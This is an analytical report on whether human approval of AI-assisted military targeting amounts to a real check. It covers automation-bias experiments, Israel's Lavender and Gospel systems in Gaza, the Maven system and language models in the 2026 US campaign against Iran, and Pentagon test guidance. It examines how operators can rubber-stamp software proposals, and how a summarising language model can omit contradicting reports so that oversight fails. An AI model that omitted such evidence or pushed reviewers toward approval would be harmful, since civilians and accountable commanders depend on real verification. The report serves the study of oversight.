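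Crowe argued that the errors probably did not change the outcome. Before anyone mentioned an F-14, the crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought Rogers would have had to treat it much the same way under that label. The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute and had not answered repeated warnings. If Crowe was right, a perfect altitude display might not have saved the passengers. Under that label, the crew had to prove that the aircraft was harmless, which is the reverse of the presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I.

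His endorsement also defended the captain and held Iran mainly responsible, so it is not neutral. Cox reports that other naval officers, including commanders who had correctly recognised an airliner, thought Rogers's own aggression had got him into the situation. Rogers had taken the ship into Iranian waters against standing orders, so the crew had to judge an unknown aircraft during a gunfight.

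### An experiment with 9,000 adults

Experiments can vary the advice while keeping the task the same, which accident inquiries cannot do. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by wing and tail features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft.

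In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% as knowledge and experience increased, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this reading, people with no background distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and the best informed rely on it about as much as they should.

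However, the curve shows how often people switched answers, which is an error only when the first answer was right. The share of switches that corrected a mistake, instead of creating one, is a more direct measure of appropriate trust. Among participants who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. People who knew more about AI seem to have chosen more carefully when to follow the machine.

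When an AI gave the advice, people who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Participants with above-average trust in AI switched substantially more when the algorithm was described as well tested, while those with below-average trust paid little attention to whether it had finished testing. If operators respond the same way, evidence from testing may do little to persuade those who distrust AI in general.

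### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers about half as often:

| How often participants changed their answer | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
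| AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Adviser described as well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Adviser described as still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The study's summary tables give overall rates of 23% and 14%, about twice as high, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The cadets switch less often in both versions.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages understate the risk because they appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. A statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice predicted rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

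The researchers recorded almost equal rates of algorithm aversion, with the public rejecting correct advice in 45.1% of the easier rounds and the cadets in 44.4%. But these figures probably include many people who did not reject anything, because the researchers counted any failure to switch answers as rejection. A participant who correctly answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept her answer would be counted as rejecting the advice.

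This seems to have happened often. The study had 702 participants with five easier rounds each, and four of its nine conditions included AI advice, so about 1,560 easier rounds should have come with advice. The study counted 1,592, so it seems to have included every such round, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. If the advice was right in about half of them, the 718 supposed rejections make up 90% of the rounds with correct advice. Most of these rejections were presumably cases of agreement, so the figures don't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias.

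#### Training or skill

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets had better calibrated trust, perhaps because of their military education and instruction in AI, but say they cannot prove the cause. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, where guessing between two options would give 50%.

Someone who is nearly guessing, and who expects an adviser to be right 70% of the time, should switch to its answer whenever it disagrees with her. She will then follow some wrong advice, which the study counts as automation bias. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should ignore the same adviser. The two could have equally good judgement about AI and differ only in how well they recognise aircraft.

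The researchers tried to rule out skill as the explanation. After they controlled for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, the cadets still followed wrong advice less often. This weakens that explanation, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and the much larger earlier survey did find that people with higher practice scores switched less.

AI education may not explain why the cadets switched less, because people's AI background had no detectable effect in the same model. The cadets also switched less when a human gave the advice, and a lesson about the limits of algorithms would not obviously make anyone ignore a human analyst. Skill, general confidence or training in decision-making would fit this pattern better.

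The most promising sign of calibration is that the cadets switched nearly twice as often for advisers described as well tested as for those described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. It is sensible to give more weight to a tested adviser, but the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the description had no connection with accuracy in this experiment. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and the usefulness of such a claim depends on the quality of the testing.

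The public was also surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when generative AI was in much wider use. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of recognising a wing, but people who have spent years catching chatbots in mistakes may treat advice from an AI differently. Because no cadets and members of the public were surveyed in the same year, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from that of the date. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested or conscientious. A fairer test would first train cadets and civilian students to the same score, then survey both groups in the same month.

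### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for less than a second each. Each picture had a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.

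In one experiment, participants gave an answer, got a robot's opinion, answered again, and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them beforehand that it could make mistakes, but its advice was actually random, and it disagreed with them half the time. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike.

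| When the robot disagreed | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Participants reversed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| They reversed the decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers, over all trials | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after hearing the robot disagree | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants who changed their answers had been less confident in them than those who kept theirs, so they were not deferring blindly. They were also more reluctant to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. The robot's appearance made little difference, so a plain targeting display would not remove the problem. The online adults reversed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text, and in 67.9% with a talking humanoid.

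Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and their participants did become less accurate. But participants could hardly discover that the robot was useless, because nobody told them which answers were right. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time in about 32% of trials, or four out of 12. The robot disagreed in six. Two extra disagreements are weak evidence that the robot is unreliable, especially to someone who already doubts their memory. The experiment shows how readily people defer when they are unsure and cannot check, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would keep deferring after seeing the machine fail.

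People may resist a machine more when it offers moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often doubted that the robot understood right and wrong, and one described it as "useful for intel" but not for advice. None of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. People don't always notice or admit what influenced them, so these accounts are weaker evidence than a count of changed decisions. Still, an operator might question software's advice that an attack is justified but not its identification of a lorry as a launcher.

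### What the experiments leave out

Few published experiments have involved serving operators. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the participants were students who had not yet become officers. They recommend similar studies of non-commissioned officers, other services and people in mid-career.

None of these tasks required participants to apply the law. In the aircraft experiments, the only question about an aircraft was whether it was an enemy, and the drone simulation rewarded killing everyone marked with an enemy symbol. Nobody had to judge whether attacking a correctly identified target justified the deaths of people living next to it. Participants also could not request another sensor pass, so the experiments could not test whether people know when to check, which is a large part of appropriate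 trust.

The advice in the experiments was wrong far more often than a force should accept from a fielded system, so they could not reproduce the most worrying form of automation bias, in which an analyst stops checking proposals after weeks of correct ones. The aircraft studies did not measure errors of omission either, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

The experiments also left out fatigue. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, while an analyst may work a whole shift at a pace set by a campaign's commanders. Tired people would probably check less, but these experiments cannot show how much less.

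Rank could make mistakes more or less likely to be caught. A junior analyst might accept a proposal because her superior wants more targets, or because she would have to justify refusing it. A more senior officer might catch her mistake, or might assume that she had already checked. Participants in these studies answered alone and did not have to explain their answers to anyone. Rogers, however, depended on reports from his crew, and Carlson kept a correct judgement to himself because of what he assumed about another ship.

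Real stakes are the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as decisions become more serious, which would make operators less deferential than the students with the robot. But the crew of the Vincennes feared for their own lives as well as others'. Because waiting for more information seemed dangerous, they had a reason to accept the first explanation that fitted an attack.

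## Whether there is time to check: Gaza and Iran

Human approval is a real check on a targeting system only if the approver would probably stop a wrong target. In Israel's war in Gaza and the US campaign against Iran, people approved targets that software had helped to find. Critics say many of these approvals were too fast to be real checks, while both militaries say people verified the targets. The number of targets alone cannot settle this dispute, because the time available for each one also depends on how many people check them and what their procedures require.

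### What makes an approval a check

An approval has to meet four conditions, and an investigator with access to the records could test each of them:

- The reviewer has enough time for the steps of the check. An investigator can time those steps in an exercise and compare the result with how long reviewers kept real files open.
- The reviewer uses information that the system did not supply. Logs can show whether she opened the original intercept, asked for another drone pass or called someone who knew the area.
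- The reviewer has the authority to refuse. An investigator can look for refused targets that somebody attacked anyway, and find out what happened to analysts who refused often.
- The rejection rate responds to errors. When the system makes more mistakes, the reviewer rejects more of its proposals.

The last condition needs some arithmetic. Suppose a share *p* of proposals is right, and the reviewer rejects a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *r* of the right ones. Her overall rejection rate is then

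(1 − *p*)*d* + *pr*

If the operator catches 80% of the system's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of true targets, she rejects about 9% of proposals when the system is 95% accurate and 27.5% when it is 70% accurate. A colleague who rejects 5% of proposals at random rejects 5% in both cases, because he is as likely to reject a true target as a false one.

A low rejection rate does not prove that reviewers approve everything without looking. With a 99% accurate system, the careful reviewer rejects just under 6% of proposals, which is hard to distinguish from her colleague's 5%. The difference would show if the system got worse, or if testers put proposals they knew to be wrong into the queue. They could do this in an exercise, or in a real campaign if they made sure nobody could attack the false targets.

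### How many people a thousand targets need

Suppose a force wants to check 1,000 targets in a day, and each reviewer works one 12-hour shift:

| Time for each target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 5 |
| 14.4 minutes | 240 | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 417 |

According to a War on the Rocks article on AI and military oversight, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure is the number of seconds in a day divided by 1,000, so it assumes that people make the decisions one at a time. Twenty people sharing the work in 12-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes per target. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve all 1,000 in about half a shift. If a force has a larger staff and still spends only 20 seconds per target, it has either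 chosen to do so or given its people other work.

The 86-second figure is more realistic for a step that only one person can perform. If every file must go to the same commander, adding analysts does not give him more time. If he worked 12 hours a day, he would have 43 seconds for each attack. Ten commanders working the same hours and sharing the decisions would have about seven minutes for each. Commanders often judge at this stage whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, so that judgement may be rushed even if analysts had plenty of time to identify the target.

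Reviewers also have less time than the average during busy periods. If ten of the twenty reviewers are on duty when 400 proposals arrive within three hours, they have four and a half minutes for each. They could leave proposals to strike fixed bunkers until the next day, but not a proposal to strike a launcher that is about to fire.

A force short of time can add reviewers or attack fewer targets. At 30 minutes per target, the same twenty people could check 480 targets a day.

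### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military has used several linked programs to find targets in Gaza. One of them, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes places to attack, such as tunnels, rocket launchers and the homes of suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* is based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It quotes a former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, who said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-supported targeting centre produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

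The Israeli military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. It had struck at most 6,231 in the 51-day war of 2014. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the total for the newer war had passed 22,000 by mid-December, and that the military claims the Gospel helped to reduce civilian casualties.

A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Another source, who had worked in the targeting centre, said staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Analysts judged this way may have a strong reason not to refuse a target, even if they have the formal authority to do so.

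Lavender is a program for finding people. In *‘Lavender’*, a second investigation for +972, Abraham (2024) reported that the army had used the program to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects, with little human oversight. According to a summary by Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Intelligence sources said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. The Conversation describes another reported program, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when people on the list returned home, often to their families.

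The most widely repeated claim about the human check is that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. It comes from one source, in a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, who said the officers used that time mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army did not require them to find out why the program had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. The sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims.

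If the 90% figure applied to a list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The reported check fails mainly because it confirms only that a target is male, not that he is a militant. It would remove any women from the list but no civilian men, whether an officer spent 20 seconds or an hour listening to a voice recording.

#### The military's denial

In an April 2024 statement, published by the Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The statement also set out the military's requirement that analysts make independent checks.

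Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute over the word "database" matters less than it seems, because a database can hold a score for each person, and an analyst could rely too heavily on that score whatever the army called the program. The army's denial that it tried to predict who was a militant matters more, and it conflicts directly with later reporting.

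#### What the Washington Post found

A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of them said that Lavender scored people by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing addresses and phone numbers could raise a person's score. Because the war has forced most of Gaza's population to move, changing address would distinguish militants from civilians much less well than in peacetime.

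The Post describes more varied checks than the claim of 20 seconds suggests. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the targeting centre, and many of the analysts had to vet proposals from the Gospel and Lavender, which took between three minutes and five hours per target. But two people said the army had relaxed its rule for confirming a Lavender prediction, from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

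Human sources can make a large difference. Suppose 90% of 37,000 names are right, and each independent source confirms 95% of the real militants and 20% of the others. These confirmation rates are invented, but they show what a change in the rule could do:

| Independent sources required | Militants who stay on the list | Other people who stay on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,300 | 3,700 |
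| One | 31,635 | 740 |
| Two | 30,053 | 148 |

The software is equally accurate in every row, but dropping one of the two sources leaves five times as many wrongly listed people on the list, along with about 1,600 more militants. Dropping both leaves 25 times as many wrongly listed people.

The army may have had enough staff to check more thoroughly. If 100 of the 300 soldiers had reviewed names in 12-hour shifts, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 in a little over two weeks. This estimate is a rough upper limit, because the same people also had to review buildings, and some of the information would have gone out of date before an attack. Still, it suggests that the length of the list did not make 20-second checks unavoidable where they happened.

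Commanders also lacked information they needed to judge a proposal. An analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A commander who knew that the software was weak at Arabic slang therefore could not tell which findings that weakness might affect.

In another case, the army used software to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program estimated the number of people from phones connecting to a nearby tower and compared it with the district's normal population. A building showed green if its estimated occupancy was 25% or less, and its file could then go to a commander. A soldier objected that the method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. Even if the estimate was right, a block that normally housed 40 people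 could show green with 10 inside.

#### Whether the fault lay in the thresholds

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing the Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

The investigation supports their point about commanders, because people chose how much confirmation a name needed. Someone also had to choose the Lavender score at which a person became a suspect. Commanders also set limits on civilian deaths. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, says that in the recent war the ratio grew to about 15 civilians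 for a low-level militant. The military says that its assessments follow the law. If the testimonies are accurate, better identification of targets would not have protected those civilians, because the approval already allowed for their deaths.

But the Post investigation does not show that the early reports were wrong. Vetting could have taken hours in some cases and seconds in others, and the person who described confirming only that the target was male gave much the same account as Abraham's sources. The two explanations are also compatible, because if commanders decide that a score and a man's voice are enough, the operator has nothing left to do that would take longer than 20 seconds.

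### The campaign against Iran

The US campaign began on 28 February 2026. Most discussion of its tempo uses the first day's figure of 1,000 targets, but US forces did not keep up that pace:

| Period | Reported number |
|---|---|
| First 12 hours | About 900 strikes |
| First 24 hours | 1,000 targets |
| First week | More than 2,000 targets |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 targets a day |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 targets |

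The strike count comes from NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026). It can't be compared directly with the other rows, because a force may strike one target several times. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) gives the totals for the first day and week, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) takes the daily rate from CSIS. The last figure is from Shoker and Dorsey, although *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after only a month. By either account, the daily average was less than half the first day's total.

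At 300 to 500 targets a day, twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts would have had between 29 and 48 minutes for each. Planners could prepare fixed targets before the war began, so the number of strikes on the first day is weak evidence of how long anyone spent checking each target. The school at Minab was among those early targets, so having time to prepare does not guarantee that anyone will look at a recent picture.

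#### What Maven did

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage for objects that might appear only briefly. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used in Iran, also recommends targets, compares available weapons and gives commanders options for a strike.

Maven also includes large language models, which let people ask the system questions in ordinary language. Manson's sources said one of them, Claude, had become central to the campaign, although its maker, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use it. Shoker and Dorsey write that language models helped identify and prioritise targets. A model that summarises twenty intelligence reports could save an analyst an hour. But if she reads only the summary, she has no information from outside the system, and she may not notice if the model left out the one report that contradicted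 the others.

Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where twenty people using Maven before 2026 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. If each group worked 12-hour shifts and handled 1,000 targets a day, the 2,000 people would have 24 person-hours for each target and the twenty would have about 14 person-minutes. The 2003 staff presumably spent much of their time finding and copying information, which software can do. They may also have spent some of it noticing reports that looked odd, and comparing the two groups' output would not necessarily show whether that checking had been lost.

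#### What is known about the review

Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told Manson that AI helped with the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could focus on "higher-level analysis and verification". He said the tools assisted experts in a rigorous process that followed US policy, military doctrine and the law.

His description includes people at the right point in the process, but leaves out how many there were, how long they had and what they looked at. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed, according to Newsmax. It is also unclear how often anyone rejected a proposed target. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credits its AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day. Over 38 days that would make 38,000, roughly three times the number US forces attacked. The difference could mean that reviewers rejected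 many proposals, that commanders saved many for later, or that the systems generated 1,000 a day only at the start of the war.

### False assurance or more time for judgement

Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that a human in the loop gives decision-support software an "illusory" legitimacy. The law requires operators to judge a target in its context, but she says the software selects the features it classes as relevant and turns them into a target profile ready for approval. In her view, the operator no longer has the surrounding facts that gave the data meaning, so approving the profile cannot amount to a legal assessment. She concludes that such software can undermine judgement as much as an autonomous weapon does.

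Her argument is strong for an operator who sees only a name and a score, but weaker for an analyst who can open the underlying data, as some Israeli analysts could, and has time to look for more. Villar accepts that software that only presents information leaves room for judgement. The same program could leave that room or remove it, depending on what the screen shows and what the procedure requires, so her conclusion applies to some uses of decision support, not all.

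Shoker and Dorsey argue, more practically, that thousands of targets can overwhelm people's capacity to verify them and take precautions, and that a model which does well in a static test may do badly in a hurried targeting operation. Enough reviewers would have time to check 13,000 targets in 38 days, but nobody outside the military knows whether the United States had enough. The government claims the checks were adequate, so critics can reasonably ask it for evidence.

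Defenders of the software argue that it does the searching and leaves people more time to think. The Israeli military told the Post that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced collateral damage. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argued that finding enemy capabilities faster makes a war shorter and less deadly.

Whether the software frees time for judgement depends on how many targets commanders then ask for. Suppose each target takes 40 minutes of gathering information and 20 minutes of judgement. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts can handle 240 targets a day. If software cuts the gathering to four minutes, the force has several options:

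| Targets a day | Minutes of judgement for each |
|---|---|
| 240 | 56 |
| 600 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 |

The software almost triples the time for judgement with 240 targets, but with 1,000 people have about half the time they had before, even though the software works perfectly. The growth in target numbers in Gaza and Iran suggests that both militaries used at least some of the saved time to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

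The War on the Rocks article takes a position between the two sides, arguing that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it with the help of AI. A second program could search for reasons not to attack, find relevant precedents, or warn a commander that a strike might upset an ally. This would add little unless the second program had different data from the first. The article also warns of a "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander sees. A commander who carefully reviewed every proposal would still not see a better target that the software had left out.

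There is little evidence that faster tools have improved judgement. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, found no evidence that early US military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm there increased after the AI was introduced, though other changes in the campaign could have caused the increase. But defenders of the technology need cases in which people used the saved time to find errors, and the public accounts of Gaza and Iran contain none.

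### The records that would decide it

Military records could settle much of this dispute, but neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published the most important ones. These would show how long people spent on each decision, which proposals they rejected and what errors investigators later found.

The time record for each target should cover everyone who worked on the file, because a commander's 20-second approval means little if three analysts spent a day on the target beforehand. The log should also show which original sources people opened and what new information they requested, since a file can stay open for an hour without anyone reading it. If most reviewers spent seconds on a target and opened nothing, the critics would be right about those approvals. The defenders' case would be much stronger if reviewers regularly opened the sources and spent more time on each target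 after the software arrived.

The rejection record should give the reason for each rejection and whether anyone later overruled it. Investigators could then compare rejection rates before and after a known change in accuracy, such as one caused by a faulty update. They would also need to know about any earlier filtering, because a commander may rarely reject anything if analysts have already removed most of the errors.

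Errors discovered after an attack are the hardest to count. Investigators who start work only when journalists find a bombed school will miss mistakes that left no witnesses or attracted no attention. A force should examine a random sample of its attacks, including those it considers successful. If investigators reliably examined 300 randomly chosen targets out of 13,000 and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%, which would still allow for as many as 130 wrong targets.

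## Testing, training and displays as grounds for trust

Operators have to decide how far to rely on a system before there are campaign records that can show how well people checked their targets. They base that decision on test results, a list of known failures, practice with the system, and what the display shows, each of which supports trust only under the conditions it covers.

### How much a test result covers

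If a classifier makes no errors in *n* tests, its true error rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 300 tests without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. But suppose the testers spread those tests over three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, two seasons, and day and night. Each of the 36 combinations then gets about eight tests, and the limit after eight tests without an error is 31%. An analyst looking at a lorry in foggy winter woodland has very little evidence of how well the system works in those conditions, even though the overall result is excellent.

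Testers can't cover every combination, so it also helps to know how the system works. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical vehicle that has learned to stop at a certain shade of red instead of at stop signs. A test route with ordinary signs wouldn't reveal this, but a tester who suspected it could check by driving the vehicle past a red barn. An operator who knows about the fault can predict mistakes in places where nobody has tested the vehicle.

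Test data can also share the faults of the training data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, therefore requires a separate set of test data that the developers never see. This set must include examples unlike those in the training data.

### Why a better average can mean worse advice

A system's overall score is an average of its accuracy in each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs. Testers choose the weights in a test, but in the field they depend on where the fighting is. Suppose a developer updates the software that flags rocket launchers, and tests both versions on 800 desert images and 200 farmland images:

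| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in desert | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy in farmland | 90% | 80% |
| Overall test score | 94% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy for a brigade with 80% of its proposals in farmland | 91% | 83.8% |

The developer can truthfully announce an improvement, while the brigade's error rate rises from 9% to about 16%.

An update can lead operators to make more mistakes even if the system's accuracy stays the same. An analyst may have learned that the old version confuses launchers with loads of pipe, so she double-checks anything that might be pipe. If the new version recognises pipe but confuses launchers with tractors, she will double-check the wrong images. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still make the person and the AI less accurate together, because the person has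 learned where the old version failed.

Performance can also drift without a system update. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a dirty camera lens. The 2024 manual tells testers to support timely detection of changes in incoming data and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. It also requires program managers to set criteria for retesting a system after fielding. These rules help only if somebody keeps monitoring the system in service.

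Operators also need to know when the software has changed. A display could show the software's version, the date of its last update, and whether anyone has tested that version in the current terrain. Until someone has, the old version's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform there.

### What testers should find out about operators

Under the US guides, testers must evaluate the operator as well as the system. The 2024 manual requires them to assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes outside the conditions it was built for, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time.

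The guidebook on AI-enabled systems, from February 2025, goes into more detail. It adopts 13 topics from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, including these:

| Topic | What the guidebook recommends |
|---|---|
| Mental models | Find out how well operators can predict what the system will do |
| Limits | Evaluate what operators know about the system's limitations |
| Trust and reliance | Measure trust across operational conditions and compare it with performance |
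| Explanations | Measure their effect on decisions and on the mission |
| Clarity of information | Check that operators understand it during realistic peaks in workload |
| Training | Test representative personnel, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews |

The last recommendation matters because a hand-picked crew may do well with a system that would confuse an ordinary crew. Testing during peaks in workload also fills a gap in the aircraft and drone experiments, which left out fatigue and the pace of a campaign.

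The guidebook treats trust as calibrated when reliance matches performance, which confuses trust with reliance. By this measure, an analyst who passes everything on only to meet a quota would count as trusting the software too much, and his superiors might send him for retraining when the quota is the problem. Testers should record what operators do and also ask them what they expect of the system.

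The autonomous-systems guidebook, published in September 2025, warns that questionnaires are not enough to evaluate a team of people and machines. Testers should examine whether a weapon supervised by a person detects anomalies and alerts the supervisor, and whether the supervisor responds effectively. If nobody supervises the weapon, they should check that it acts reliably within its commander's intent. But the guidebook acknowledges that the department's measures of such teamwork are not yet comprehensive or mature. The February guidebook also says there is no ready-made measure of the effect of explanations.

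The guides also leave a gap for targeting software. The September guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, and the 2024 manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models. The February guidebook covers decision aids but defers fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions. A program that summarises intelligence for a targeting cell therefore gets much less specific guidance than a drone, although its mistakes could lead to the same strike.

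### The loss of staff at the Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that wrote the 2024 manual, oversees tests of whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office previously had 82 civilians and 12 service members, so the order cut its staff by just over half.

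A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee testing for the 173 weapon programs on its 2025 list. The testing office's staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, including some in fields where they lacked expertise. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Soldiers would not know to allow for shortfalls that nobody had found.

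Oversight of weapons that the Pentagon buys through a faster process is also limited. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's list included only 15 such programs in February 2026. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand that work.

Hegseth justified the order by saying that an internal review had found redundant work. The armed services still carry out the tests, and former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. The GAO's findings also concern weapons in general, so they do not show that any particular AI system went untested.

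But AI makes the loss of staff harder to manage, because the department expects the office's work to grow. The February guidebook says that test teams that might normally shrink once a weapon is in service will have to stay in place for AI systems, whose performance can change.

### The Army's attempt to measure trust

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of establishing that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people interact with them. An Army laboratory took on the measurement of soldiers' trust in armed robots. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how it collected data from 114 soldiers at six events:

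| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the armed drones and four-legged robots expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Live demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems, handled them and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| Mock battles | 18 | Trained and fought with the systems over three weeks, by day and night |
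| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire trials | 24 | Used a real drone (18 soldiers) or a real four-legged robot (6 soldiers) |

The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones drew mostly on civilians or on young personnel with little operational experience. With advice from West Point, they asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy". The questions covered actions such as giving covering fire, avoiding fire on friendly troops, and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision.

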